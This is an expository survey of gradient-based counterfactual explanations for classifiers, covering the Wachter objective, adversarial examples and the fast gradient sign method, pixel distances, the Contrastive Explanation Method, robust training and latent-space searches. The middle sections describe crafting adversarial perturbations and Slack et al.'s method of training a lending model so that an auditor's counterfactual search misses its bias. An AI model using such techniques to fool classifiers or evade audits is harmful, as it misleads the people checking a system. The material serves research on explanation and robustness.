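# Gradient-based counterfactuals in latent spaces, and how they fail on images and other continuous inputs

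## What a gradient-based counterfactual is

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a model's decision by showing a changed input for which the same model would have decided differently. The original input is called the query, and the changed input is the counterfactual. In the usual example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan, and the explanation is that they would have been offered one with an income of £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, where they proposed the method, partly for legal reasons. A bank could tell a customer what would have changed the decision without having to explain how a network with millions of parts works internally.

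If the model is a neural network, that changed input can be found using derivatives, which measure how fast the output would change if each number in the input changed slightly. A gradient-based method follows these derivatives, adjusting the input until the model gives the wanted output. This works reasonably well on a table with eight or ten columns. But a small colour photograph contains nearly 200,000 numbers, and on images the plain method tends to produce noise that nobody can see. Since about 2018, researchers have therefore run much of the search inside generative models, which produce whole images from a compressed description.

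### The smallest change that does the job

Write *x* for the query, *f* for the model, *y′* for the output someone wants to see instead, and *x′* for a candidate counterfactual. The problem is then

minimise *d*(*x*, *x′*) subject to *f*(*x′*) = *y′*,

where *d* is some measure of the distance between two inputs. Without the distance, any input with the wanted output would do, and most of those differ from the query in a hundred irrelevant ways.

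With a linear model, we can find the nearest counterfactual by hand. Suppose an applicant has two attributes, *a* and *b*, and the score is 2*a* + *b* − 4, with approval above zero and refusal below. At (1, 1), the score is −1. Adding one unit of *a* raises the score by 2, and adding one unit of *b* raises it by 1. These two rates form the gradient, (2, 1), which points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. The shortest path to the boundary follows that direction. Moving by *t* times (2, 1) raises the score by 5*t*. The applicant needs an increase of 1, so *t* is 0.2 and the change is (0.4, 0.2). At the new point, (1.4, 1.2), the score is zero, and any further move in the same direction leads to approval.

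Which change is shortest depends on the distance *d*. If *d* adds up the absolute changes in *a* and *b* (the Manhattan distance), then (0.4, 0.2) has length 0.6, while raising *a* alone by 0.5 also reaches the boundary and has length only 0.5. The choice of distance can therefore change the explanation for the same model and query.

A poorly scaled distance can produce unrealistic counterfactuals. Wachter et al. trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With an unscaled squared distance, and with race restricted to its two valid codes, the search returned a grade-point average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Grade-point averages span a far narrower range than exam scores, but the distance treated a one-point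 change in either as the same size. They then used a Manhattan distance that divides each variable by its typical spread in the data. The grade-point averages no longer changed, and the first student's counterfactual lowered the exam score from 39 to 34.

### From a constraint to a penalty

No formula lists all the inputs for which a neural network gives a certain output, so the constraint is hard to impose directly. Wachter and colleagues turned it into a penalty:

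min over *x′*, max over *λ*: *λ* (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*).

The squared term is the output loss, which is zero when the model gives the wanted output and grows as the output gets further from it. The distance term is the same *d* as before, and the weight *λ* sets how much extra distance is acceptable for a better output. Training adjusts the model's parameters to fit the data. The counterfactual search uses the same gradient-based method, but keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input.

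The linear case shows why one maximises over *λ*. With the squared straight-line distance and a *λ* of 1, the best compromise is a change of about (0.33, 0.17), which leaves the score at −0.17, still a refusal. With *λ* at 10 the score is about −0.02, and with 100 about −0.002. The score never quite reaches the target, because near the target the loss is almost flat while the distance term keeps pulling the solution back toward the query. So one solves the problem, raises *λ*, and solves again until the miss is small enough to ignore. In the 2017 paper's diabetes example, the target risk was 0.5 and the published counterfactuals score 0.51.

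Later papers vary this objective and don't all put the weight *λ* on the same term, which matters when comparing them. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026), for instance, applies *λ* to the distance term, so a large value keeps the counterfactual near the query instead of pushing it toward the target. For classifiers, the output loss is commonly cross-entropy, which grows as the probability of the target class shrinks. Whatever its form, the loss has to vary with how close a candidate is to the target. *CounterFlowNet* (2026), which scores candidates with a reward, avoids a yes-or-no validity score because it doesn't measure how close a failed candidate came. The problem is worse for gradient methods, because a yes-or-no output has a derivative of zero almost everywhere.

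### One step, and then many

A single step of gradient descent computes the gradient of the whole objective with respect to *x′* and moves *x′* a little way against it:

*x′* ← *x′* − *η* ∇[*λ* (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)],

with *η* a small number, the step size. Start the linear example at (1, 1) with *λ* = 1 and *η* = 0.05. The loss contributes 2 × (−1) × (2, 1) = (−4, −2) and the distance contributes nothing yet, so the first step lands on (1.2, 1.1), where the score is −0.5. On the second step the distance term begins to pull back, and the point moves only to (1.28, 1.14), with a score of −0.3. The steps go on shrinking toward the compromise described above.

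A linear model's gradient is the same everywhere, (2, 1) in this case, so one jump is enough. A deep network is nonlinear at every layer, so the gradient at the query describes the output only near the query, and a long jump in that direction may reach a point where the output has dropped again. The search therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Altmeyer and his co-authors run a set number of steps and accept the result once the probability of the wanted class passes a threshold.

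Such a search can also get stuck in a local minimum, a point from which every small move makes the objective worse even though a better solution lies further off. The search may stop there with the decision unchanged, or with a change much larger than necessary. The 2017 remedy was to start several times from random values and keep the best result; the choice of optimiser mattered little. If a gradient search finds no counterfactual near a query, that is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

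### Flipping a class and shifting a number

For a classifier, the model's boundary between two classes defines the target. The same holds for an agent that picks one action from a short list. A continuous output has no such boundary, so someone must decide beforehand how far the output should move and in which direction. In the linear example, raising the output by 1 takes a change of (0.4, 0.2), raising it by 3 takes (1.2, 0.6), and lowering it by 1 takes (−0.4, −0.2). These changes are all multiples of the same vector. This isn't guaranteed in a deep network, where the change that raises the output may bear little relation to the change that lowers it.

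There are two conventions for choosing the target. One fixes the level, as in the law-school example, where the target was an average grade, so the prediction had to fall for a student at 0.17 and rise for one at −0.77. The other fixes the shift. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 counterfactual methods on 18 mostly tabular datasets, set every regression target at the original prediction plus 20 per cent of the variable's range. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025), which explains networks that predict a number from a photograph, calls the chosen level the reference value and stops when the prediction is within 0.05 of it. It found that the features that changed depended on where the prediction was in the range, and that large shifts needed large visible alterations.

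Success is a matter of degree here too. Both regression methods in the *CEL* comparison missed their targets by about 0.1 on average, which is about half the requested rise of 0.2 on outputs that run from 0 to 1.

### Three qualities that compete

Researchers judge counterfactuals mainly on validity, proximity and plausibility. A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the wanted output for it. The flip rate is the share of queries for which this succeeds; for continuous outputs, researchers measure the remaining gap to the target. Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the query under a stated distance. Plausibility is whether it could have come from the same source as the real data. Plausibility is the hardest to measure, and researchers usually approximate it with an outlier score or the probability density that a statistical model of the data assigns to the counterfactual.

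The query itself has perfect proximity but no validity, and points very near it tend to share its prediction, as the documentation of the R package *counterfactuals* (2023) notes. A valid counterfactual therefore always gives up some proximity, and making it plausible requires a larger change. Suppose that in the linear example all the approved applicants on record cluster around (3, 2). The counterfactual (1.4, 1.2) is valid and close, but it lies in a gap with no real applicants. Moving it to (3, 2) makes it plausible but makes the change five times as long. *CountARFactuals* (2024) describes the same conflict in general terms, explaining that requiring proximity produces unrealistic results when the dense regions of data lie far from the decision boundary.

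Furman and colleagues found that no method did best on every measure. The Wachter search and another method that favours small changes produced closer counterfactuals, but these sometimes fell where data are sparse. A method built on recorded cases produced counterfactuals that were nearest the data but furthest from the query. Two methods that used a generative model got near-perfect validity and strong plausibility without moving especially far from the query, so on tables the conflict between closeness and plausibility looks manageable for a method that uses some information about the data. For time series, *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) reports that its own method produced somewhat less close counterfactuals than the Wachter search but kept one outlier score below 0.1, while the Wachter search's scores ranged toward 0.4.

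Validity and proximity are especially inadequate as criteria for images. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) notes that adding a faint noise pattern to an image can produce an adversarial example that satisfies both criteria without showing anything a person would count as a change.

### Latent codes and the data manifold

Nearly every possible grid of pixels looks like television static. Photographs of faces occupy a thin region of the space of all such grids, and researchers call such a region the data manifold. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) requires a counterfactual to lie on the manifold as well as flip the decision.

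Nobody has an equation for the manifold of faces, so researchers use a generative model instead. Its decoder turns a latent code, typically a short list of numbers, into a full input, and an encoder turns an input into a code. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) defines the manifold as everything the decoder can produce. This definition is convenient, but it depends on the decoder, which may be unable to produce some real images and may produce others that don't resemble anything real.

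Four families of generative model recur in this literature:

- An autoencoder trains an encoder and a decoder together to reproduce each input after squeezing it through a short code; the variational kind adds randomness to the code so that neighbouring codes also decode sensibly.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a decoder against a second network that learns to tell its output from real data.
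- A normalizing flow is a network that runs exactly in both directions, which gives it a computable probability density but also makes its code as long as the input.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise in small steps, so that it can start from pure noise and end with an image.

With any of them, a search can adjust the latent code and let the decoder draw the result, instead of adjusting pixels.

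### Explaining the model and explaining the world

A counterfactual describes what the model would do if its input were different. The original 2017 paper states explicitly that such statements concern a system's beliefs, which "need not reflect reality", and require no causal knowledge. In the law-school example, the counterfactuals for the two Black students included a change of race to white. This shows that the network had absorbed a bias from its training data, but not what determines anyone's grades. Although a change of race in a counterfactual shows that the model's decision depends on race, the absence of such a change does not show that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the things the decision depends on.

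Altmeyer and colleagues distinguish plausible counterfactuals, which fit the real data of the target class, from faithful ones, which fit what the model has learned about that class. The two coincide when the model has learned the class correctly. They differ for an image classifier that recognises horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. The faithful counterfactual deletes the tag and leaves the horse intact, and the classifier no longer labels the image a horse. This change is irrelevant to whether the image shows a horse, but it accurately explains the classifier's decision. Researchers call such a model a "Clever Hans", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually reading its questioner's posture. Bender and colleagues argue that an unrealistic-looking counterfactual that exposes this kind of rule is more useful than a realistic-looking one that does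 not. Requiring realism can even mislead, because a search restricted to believable images may return sensible-looking changes for a model that also responds to nonsense.

Saliency maps are an older and more familiar kind of explanation for images. They colour each pixel by its influence on the output, often using the gradient at the query. For the linear score, a saliency map would give 2 for *a* and 1 for *b* at every point, including (1, 1), but it would not show that changing them by 0.4 and 0.2 is enough. On a brain scan, it can mark the region behind a tumour diagnosis, but Oueslati and colleagues point out that a doctor may need to know whether the shape, size or texture of that region drove the decision. In the horse photograph, it might well highlight the corner with the tag, but it takes a counterfactual to show whether removing the tag would change the label or whether the horse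 would have to be removed as well.

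## Following the gradient in the input itself, 2013–2022

The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed for loan decisions already existed for photographs, under another name and with another purpose. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to know how stable an image classifier is under small changes. They took an image *x* and a label *l* that was wrong for it, and looked for the smallest change *r* that would make the classifier give *x* + *r* the label *l*, with every pixel staying between 0 and 1. An exact solution was out of reach, so they minimised

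*c*|*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*)

and adjusted *c* until the label changed. This is the penalty form of the counterfactual objective, except that the weight sits on the distance instead of the output loss.

The search succeeded on every image Szegedy and his co-authors tried, and the changes were nearly invisible. The average change over 64 images was about 0.0065 per pixel (root mean square), less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labeled every altered photograph in their published set "ostrich". The team named such images adversarial examples.

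Random noise has a much weaker effect. On MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten digits, a classifier still got half the digits right when random noise had made them barely readable to a person. Targeted changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. Changes designed for one network can also fool another. Examples built for a network with 200 units in each hidden layer fooled a smaller one 20 per cent of the time, while somewhat stronger random noise never fooled it.

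### Why the number of inputs matters

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only a linear score, like the one for the loan applicant in the previous section. Such a score multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the average size of a weight is *m*, then moving every input by a tiny amount *ε*, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by *ε* × *m* × *n*. No input changes by more than *ε*, however many inputs there are.

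A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With an average weight of 0.01, moving each input by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, shifts the score by about 5.9. In a standard logistic classifier, that is enough to raise a predicted probability from 5 per cent to 95 per cent. With four such inputs, the same step shifts the score by about 0.00016, and moving all four across their whole range shifts it by only 0.04. A gradient search therefore has to make changes that a person would notice in a table with few columns, but not in an image.

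The shift reaches 5.9 only when each input's change has the same sign as its weight. If each of the 150,528 inputs moves up or down by 1/255 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.015. So a classifier can be almost unaffected by ordinary camera noise and still be very sensitive to one particular pattern of the same strength.

For a deep network, Goodfellow and his co-authors replaced the weights with the gradient at the query. Their fast gradient sign method makes a single step,

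*x′* = *x* + *ε* sign(∇ *J*(*x*, *y*)),

where *J* is the loss the network was trained on and *y* is the correct label. With *ε* at 0.25 on MNIST, the error rate of one deep network rose to 89.4 per cent, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6 per cent. (A change of 0.25 is visible, but people read the altered digits without difficulty.)

Their simplest experiment matters most for counterfactuals. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s with 1.6 per cent error, and a single step raised the error to 99 per cent. The step is exact for a linear model, so the search can't get stuck in a local minimum or otherwise go wrong. Yet even though the gradient describes the classifier correctly, a person looking at the pattern it adds can't see what it has to do with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

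It's less clear that linearity explains the behaviour of deep networks. Many networks are linear in pieces, with the slope changing at the joins. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, whereas they would lie on the same piece if the linear explanation held in full. It also found more joins along the adversarial direction than along random ones. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption, which may be a little strong, because a count of joins doesn't measure how much the slope changes at each. But another result also fits badly with linearity. According to a survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), single-step attacks on the large ImageNet photograph collection gave error rates of 63 to 69 per cent for step sizes from 2 to 32.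 On a linear model, a step sixteen times as long would shift the score sixteen times as far. Many small changes can still add up to a large one, but that arithmetic doesn't predict how a particular network will respond.

### What pixel distance measures

On an image, the usual distance penalties can encourage senseless changes instead of preventing them. For example, a black frame of 80 by 80 pixels, about the size that a game-playing agent receives, might contain one white 2-by-2 object, and the natural counterfactual might move that object. The table gives the penalty for several changes under the straight-line distance (L2) and the Manhattan distance.

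| Change to the frame | L2 distance | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| Move the object sideways by 1 pixel | 2 | 4 |
| Move it by 2 pixels, clear of its old place | 2.83 | 8 |
| Move it by 60 pixels | 2.83 | 8 |
| Add a haze of 0.03 to every pixel | 2.4 | 192 |
| Turn one black pixel white | 1 | 1 |

Once the object no longer overlaps its old position, four pixels have gone dark and four have lit up, so the L2 distance is √8, or 2.83, however far the object moves. The haze has an L2 distance of 0.03 × √6,400, or 2.4. Under L2, an almost invisible haze is therefore a smaller change than moving the object two pixels to the left. The haze can also shift a linear score with weights of size 0.01 by up to 1.92, while moving the object can shift it by at most 0.08.

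The distance also doesn't indicate where the object should go. Past the second pixel, its derivative with respect to the object's position is zero, so a short move and a long one give the same distance. The search also can't move the object directly, because it can only make individual pixels brighter or darker. It would have to fade out the object while fading in a copy elsewhere, passing through images with two half-bright copies. The gradient will lead there only if those intermediate images already bring the output closer to the target.

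The Manhattan distance ranks the moved object much closer to the original than the haze, at 8 against 192, and Wachter et al. preferred it for this kind of reason. But Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a penalty on the number of changed pixels rules out simple global changes such as different lighting. A slightly brighter photograph is ordinary, yet its Manhattan distance from the original is the same as the haze's. Another weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that the smallest visible change by this measure is a single stray pixel.

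### The Contrastive Explanation Method

Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, adapted attack methods of this kind to produce explanations. Their Contrastive Explanation Method looks for what they call a pertinent negative, something whose absence the decision depends on. Their medical example is a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever. The diagnosis is flu and not pneumonia because the patient has no chills and isn't bringing up sputum. For a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative might be a short horizontal line at the top, since the network would read the digit as a 5 if the line were there. The query plus its pertinent negative is a counterfactual. (The method also finds pertinent positives, the smallest part of an image that gets the same label on its own.)

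Write *δ* for the change, *s*₀ for the network's score for the original class and *s*₁ for its highest score among the other classes. The method minimises

*c* · max(*s*₀ − *s*₁, −*κ*) + *β*‖*δ*‖₁ + ‖*δ*‖₂² + *γ*‖*x* + *δ* − AE(*x* + *δ*)‖₂².

The term with *c* falls until some other class leads by a margin *κ*, then stays constant. It doesn't specify a target class, so the search moves toward whichever class is easiest to reach. The next two terms are the Manhattan distance and the squared L2 distance. The last term passes the candidate through an autoencoder, AE, and measures how much the output differs from the candidate. An autoencoder trained on digits reproduces digits well and other things badly, so a large error suggests that the candidate has left the data manifold. The search still works on pixels, and the autoencoder only adds a penalty to the loss.

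Each iteration follows the gradient of all the terms except the Manhattan distance. It then shrinks every pixel's change toward zero by *β*, and sets any change smaller than *β* to zero. With *β* at 0.05, a change of 0.03 would become zero. Finally, it clips the change so that it can only add signal, which on MNIST means adding white to a black background.

The method gives readable results on digits. The classifier was 99.4 per cent accurate, and the published examples turn a 4 into a 9 by adding a horizontal stroke. The added strokes are bolder when the autoencoder term is included. Dhurandhar and colleagues also applied the method to company invoices, where specialists accepted the pertinent negatives for 94.7 per cent of 45 cases, and to brain scans of people with and without autism. On all three datasets, adding the pertinent negative changed the class every time.

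That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures only validity, and the 2013 search for adversarial examples also succeeded every time. The digits themselves and the specialists' verdicts are better evidence, but both come from favourable cases. Invoices have named attributes, and a digit is a few white strokes on black, so one more stroke often makes a different digit.

Game frames are harder. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tried the method on Atari-playing agents whose input is 80 by 80 grey frames. They looked for the smallest change to a frame that would make the agent choose a different action. Even after they searched extensively over the method's settings, it produced frames that were either identical to the original or covered in "snow", specks scattered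 across the screen. The team judged these frames too poor to use even as the comparison in a study with human raters.

Olson and colleagues blame the high dimension of the frames. The shrinkage step might explain how high dimension produces these two outcomes, although nobody has tested this. If *β* is larger than every useful pixel change, the step removes them all and the frame stays the same. If *β* is smaller, the pixels with the largest gradients change, wherever they are. No value of *β* makes these pixels form a ship. The rule that changes may only add signal is a further obstacle, because moving a ship requires erasing it from its old place.

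### A search that depends on where it starts

Haze is not a problem in tables of named variables. Goldwasser and Hooker consider the penalised search generally effective there, though its weights are awkward to tune. But the search is still local, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* how badly that can mislead someone who relies on it.

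They imagined a lender who wants to favour men while passing an audit. The auditor runs a counterfactual search for rejected men and rejected women and compares how large a change each group needs for approval. The lender trains a network for which the two groups appear to need changes of similar size. But if someone first shifts a man's data by a small fixed amount, *δ*, the same search finds a much smaller change that gets him approved. In their example, *δ* is half a year of age.

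The trick works because the objective has several local minima. The lender shapes the network so that a search starting at the true data ends at a distant minimum, while one starting from slightly shifted data ends at a near one. To train such a network, Slack and colleagues needed to know how the end point of a search moves when the network's weights change. They calculated this from the fact that the objective's derivative is zero at the end of a completed search, without access to the search program's code.

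One of their two datasets describes American communities by 99 numeric variables, and the network predicts whether a community has violent crime. The search of Wachter et al. gave an average cost of 35.68 for communities in the protected group (those with a Black majority) and 35.31 for the others, close enough that an auditor would treat them as equal. With the shift, the average for the other communities fell to 1.76, a factor of 20. The network was 80.9 per cent accurate, against 81.2 per cent for one trained without the manipulation. A check for unrealistic results wouldn't have exposed the manipulation either, because the low-cost counterfactuals looked more like real data than the higher-cost ones. On German credit records, with seven numeric variables, costs fell only by a factor of about two.

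The shift was possible because the standard search had missed a closer counterfactual for the same communities. Starting from random points, which Wachter and colleagues suggested as a remedy for local minima, cut the advantage from roughly 17- or 20-fold to about fourfold. Adding noise to the query before the search cut it to 1.2-fold, but that network's accuracy was only 75.3 per cent. Smaller networks and fewer variables also helped.

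These results concern tabular inputs and networks built to deceive. They don't show that ordinary training produces such surfaces, or that the attack carries over to photographs. Slack and colleagues suspect that the attack worked better with 99 variables than with seven because a larger space gives more room to shape the surface. If they're right, images would offer even more room. But the training requires inverting a matrix whose size grows with the number of variables, and for images this calculation would have to be approximated.

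### Do the two differ in kind?

Wachter et al. described an adversarial change to an image as "a counterfactual by a different name". They thought a useful counterfactual differed from an attack by using a suitable distance and producing a result that belongs to a possible world. Browne and Swift replied in *Semantics and explanation* (2020) that finding counterfactuals and finding adversarial examples are formally the same problem, and that neither condition separates them. Freiesleben took up the question in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), as did Pawelczyk and colleagues in 2022. In 2026, Zaher and colleagues still described it as a matter of considerable debate.

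Sparsity can't reliably separate counterfactual explanations from adversarial attacks, even though attacks usually make small changes to many pixels and people prefer explanations that mention few things. Browne and Swift argue this from one-pixel attacks. Su and colleagues had shown that for most images, changing a single pixel is enough to get at least one wrong label. Such a change is visible and as sparse as possible, but it explains nothing. Other measures of distance may still work. Zaher and colleagues hold that a distance based on features closer to human perception can separate the two, which seems right as far as it goes. The calculation with the haze and the moved object is a problem for distances that compare images pixel by pixel, but not for one that would register an object's movement.

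The appeal to possible worlds starts from a suggestion by Wachter et al. that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They warned that counterfactuals wouldn't be reliable for images until researchers could describe that space better. Browne and Swift object that manipulated images are possible, since people make and alter images all the time. Attackers have printed adversarial images and photographed them with poor cameras, and classifiers still got them wrong. The images may still be very unlikely, and Browne and Swift concede that such specific noise would rarely arise by chance. Plausibility is a more useful test than possibility, and it excludes such noise. But it isn't enough, because some adversarial examples look like ordinary data, as Zaher and colleagues note in agreeing with Browne and Swift on this point.

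Browne and Swift attribute the difference to what the changed variables mean. People already reason about income, age and grade-point average, so an applicant can learn something from a change in them. If changing someone's race flips a hiring decision, the counterfactual explains the decision by giving a reason to reject it. A single pixel, by contrast, means almost nothing. They conclude that deep networks will become explainable only if researchers can find out what the networks' internal features represent, and note that nobody has reliably shown that those features match human concepts.

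This fits the history well, since the same search worked on tables and failed on photographs. But an explanation can use meaningful variables and still be absurd, like the law student's counterfactual grade-point average of −1.6. Pixels mean little individually, yet together they can form the line that turns a 3 into a 5, which is a sensible explanation. It seems better to ask whether the change as a whole means something to the person looking at it, though this criterion is hard to turn into a formula and different people may apply it differently.

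Another possible distinction comes from the usual definition of an adversarial example, which Goodfellow and colleagues give as an altered input that gets an incorrect answer. A counterfactual's new answer doesn't have to be wrong. When a 3 gains a stroke and becomes a 5, the new label is right. This distinction works for digits but not for loans, where, as Browne and Swift observe in another context, there's no independent truth to compare the decision with. It's also awkward for the horse classifier from the previous section, because the photograph without its copyright tag is an adversarial example by this definition and also the best explanation of that classifier.

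So the computation is the same, and the two categories overlap. The haze differs from the deleted tag because a person can see the tag and say what it is. Both accurately show what the model responds to. A developer testing a network's security may want the haze, but a doctor asking about a scan can't use it.

### Counterfactuals from robust classifiers

If an ordinary classifier's gradient is accurate but unreadable, one can change the classifier, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with adversarial training. Throughout training, they generated new adversarial examples against the current network and weighted the loss on these examples equally with the loss on the clean images. This produced an early form of robust classifier, whose output stays the same under small worst-case changes to the input.

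On MNIST, the error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. The network's weights also became more localised and easier to interpret. Training with random noise of the same size had hardly any effect, leaving error rates of 86 to 90 per cent, so the benefit came from using the worst-case direction. However, when the robust network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4 per cent.

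A linear classifier shows why adversarial training makes gradients easier to read. Suppose a certain pixel is 0.1 brighter in the average 7 than in the average 3, which puts each class 0.05 from the midpoint. A weight of *w* on that pixel adds 0.05*w* to the average margin in favour of the right class, but an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.25 can subtract 0.25*w*. In the worst case, the pixel does more harm than good, so adversarial training pushes its weight toward zero. A pixel in a stroke that only 7s have might differ by 0.8 between the classes. It adds 0.4*w*, more than the attacker can remove, so it keeps its weight. This calculation uses only averages and ignores how neighbouring pixels vary together, but it shows the tendency. The thousands of faint weights that made the haze effective disappear, and the remaining gradient points at the strokes, so a search that follows it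 has to make a visible change.

Later work found the same in larger networks. Zaher and colleagues credit three teams with obtaining meaningful counterfactuals from robust models (Santurkar and colleagues in 2019, Augustin and colleagues in 2020, and Boreiko and colleagues in 2022), and cite several others who found that the gradients of such models line up with what people perceive. Oueslati and colleagues agree that robust models give more coherent counterfactuals, but add that these models are harder to train and often much less accurate. On MNIST, however, adversarial training reduced the error on clean digits from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent.

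The larger difficulty is that a counterfactual from a robust classifier explains the robust classifier. If a hospital uses an ordinary network, training a robust one on the same scans produces a second model with different weights, and the two can disagree about the changes in question. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial examples built against their ordinary network fooled their robust one only 19.6 per cent of the time. A counterfactual search on the robust network would miss most of those changes, and its clean-looking results would not show that the ordinary network responds to them. Zaher and colleagues therefore use robust networks only to measure distance, and the classifier they explain is still the ordinary one. The hospital could instead put the robust network into service, so that the explanations describe the model making the decisions, but any loss of accuracy would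 depend on its scans.

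## Searching the latent space of an autoencoder, 2018–2022

From 2018 on, several teams kept the original classifier and restricted the search, rather than switching to a robust classifier. They adjusted the latent code of an autoencoder, which can hold from sixteen to a few thousand numbers, and used the decoder to regenerate the whole image after each step. A decoder trained on faces should be unable to produce a face covered in faint, precisely arranged noise.

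### The gradient of a latent code

Write *E* for the encoder, *G* for the decoder and *z* for the latent code, so that the decoded image is *G*(*z*) and the model's output for it is *f*(*G*(*z*)). A small change in one latent number moves many pixels at once, and each of those pixels moves the output a little. The total effect is each pixel's movement times the output's sensitivity to that pixel, added up over all the pixels. This is the chain rule of calculus, and for all the latent numbers together it reads

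∇*z* *f*(*G*(*z*)) = *J*(*z*)ᵀ ∇*x* *f*(*x*), with *x* = *G*(*z*).

The gradient on the right is the pixel gradient from the previous section. *J* is the decoder Jacobian, with one row per pixel and one column per latent number. Its transpose, *J*ᵀ, converts a gradient over pixels into a gradient over latent numbers.

Suppose an image has four pixels and its latent code has two numbers. Raising the first number brightens pixels 1 and 2 equally, and raising the second brightens pixels 3 and 4 equally. If the pixel gradient is (0.3, 0.2, 0.9, −0.9), a search in pixel space will mostly brighten pixel 3 and darken pixel 4. The latent gradient is (0.5, 0), because 0.3 and 0.2 add up while 0.9 and −0.9 cancel. The latent search brightens pixels 1 and 2 together and leaves pixels 3 and 4 unchanged. The same happens with photographs, because the haze depended on changing 150,528 inputs independently,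 and a decoder with a few hundred latent numbers can't do that.

The full search is a loop:

1. Encode the query to get a starting code, *z* = *E*(*x*).
2. Decode the code into an image.
3. Run the model on that image and compute the objective, which combines the output loss with a distance from the query.
4. Differentiate the objective with respect to the code, back through the model and the decoder.
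5. Move the code a small step against that gradient.
6. Return to step 2, unless the decision has flipped, in which case the current image is the counterfactual.

The model, encoder and decoder stay fixed throughout. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the product in step 4 directly, without writing out the Jacobian. For a small colour photograph and a code of 128 numbers, the Jacobian would have 19 million entries.

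### xGEMs and REVISE

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, used this loop to minimise

*L*(*x*, *G*(*z*)) + *λ* ℓ(*f*(*G*(*z*)), *y′*),

where *L* is a distance between the query and the decoded image, and ℓ is the loss for the wanted label. Their next method, REVISE, appeared in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019). It starts from a stricter problem, which is to find the nearest input that gets the wanted output and whose probability density under the real data exceeds some threshold. That density is hard to compute, so REVISE settles for inputs that the decoder can produce. It minimises the same two terms, but with *λ* on the distance, and stops as soon as the code crosses the decision boundary.

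Both methods change the code but measure distance between images, so moving an object a short way can produce as large a distance as moving it a long way. Measuring distance between codes avoids this, but the result then depends on how the decoder maps codes to images. Changing one latent coordinate by one unit may change the colour of someone's hair, while changing another by the same amount does almost nothing.

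In the 2018 experiments on handwritten digits, a search from 5 towards 7 passed through images that look like 7s to a person but that the classifier labelled 8. Another test used CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Joshi's team trained two classifiers to tell black hair from blond. One learned from all the available faces with either hair colour, and the other only from black-haired men and blond women, so it could use gender as a shortcut. The team then used a separate network to check whether each counterfactual had changed the person's apparent gender. It had for 17 per cent of faces with the first classifier and 43 per cent with the second. Among blond women, the share rose from 5 to 50 per cent.

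The search clearly detected the planted shortcut, but the numbers are harder to interpret for either classifier on its own. Even with the first classifier, the search changed the gender of 45.5 per cent of black-haired men when it turned their hair blond. The published averages imply that only about 6 per cent of the blond faces in the test were men. The classifier may have learned to associate blond hair with women, or the decoder may have been bad at drawing blond men, and the experiment can't be used to determine which.

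Joshi and colleagues used credit records instead of images for REVISE. For one client, an earlier method for linear models produced a counterfactual that raised the latest payment from 80 to 6,010 and changed the client's marital status. REVISE, applied to a neural network, spread the change over several attributes, but it put the client's highest bill in six months at about 1,549 and the most recent bill at about 2,060. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that both can't be true. The decoder had learned only roughly how the two amounts are related. Anyone can spot this contradiction in a table, but non-specialists might miss a similar mistake in a medical scan.

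### Latent Shift and its reader study

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, reduced the loop to a single gradient. They encode a chest X-ray, compute the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the code once, and then move along that direction by different amounts:

*z*λ = *z* + *λ* ∂*f*(*G*(*z*))/∂*z*.

Here *λ* is the length of the move, not a penalty weight. Positive values exaggerate the features that raised the prediction, and negative values remove them. The decoded images, shown in order, form a short looping video in which an enlarged heart might shrink to normal size. The objective has no distance term. Instead, a simple search over *λ* sets the two ends of the video, where the prediction has fallen by 30 per cent and risen by 5 per cent. The team found the videos clearest when they showed the disease being removed.

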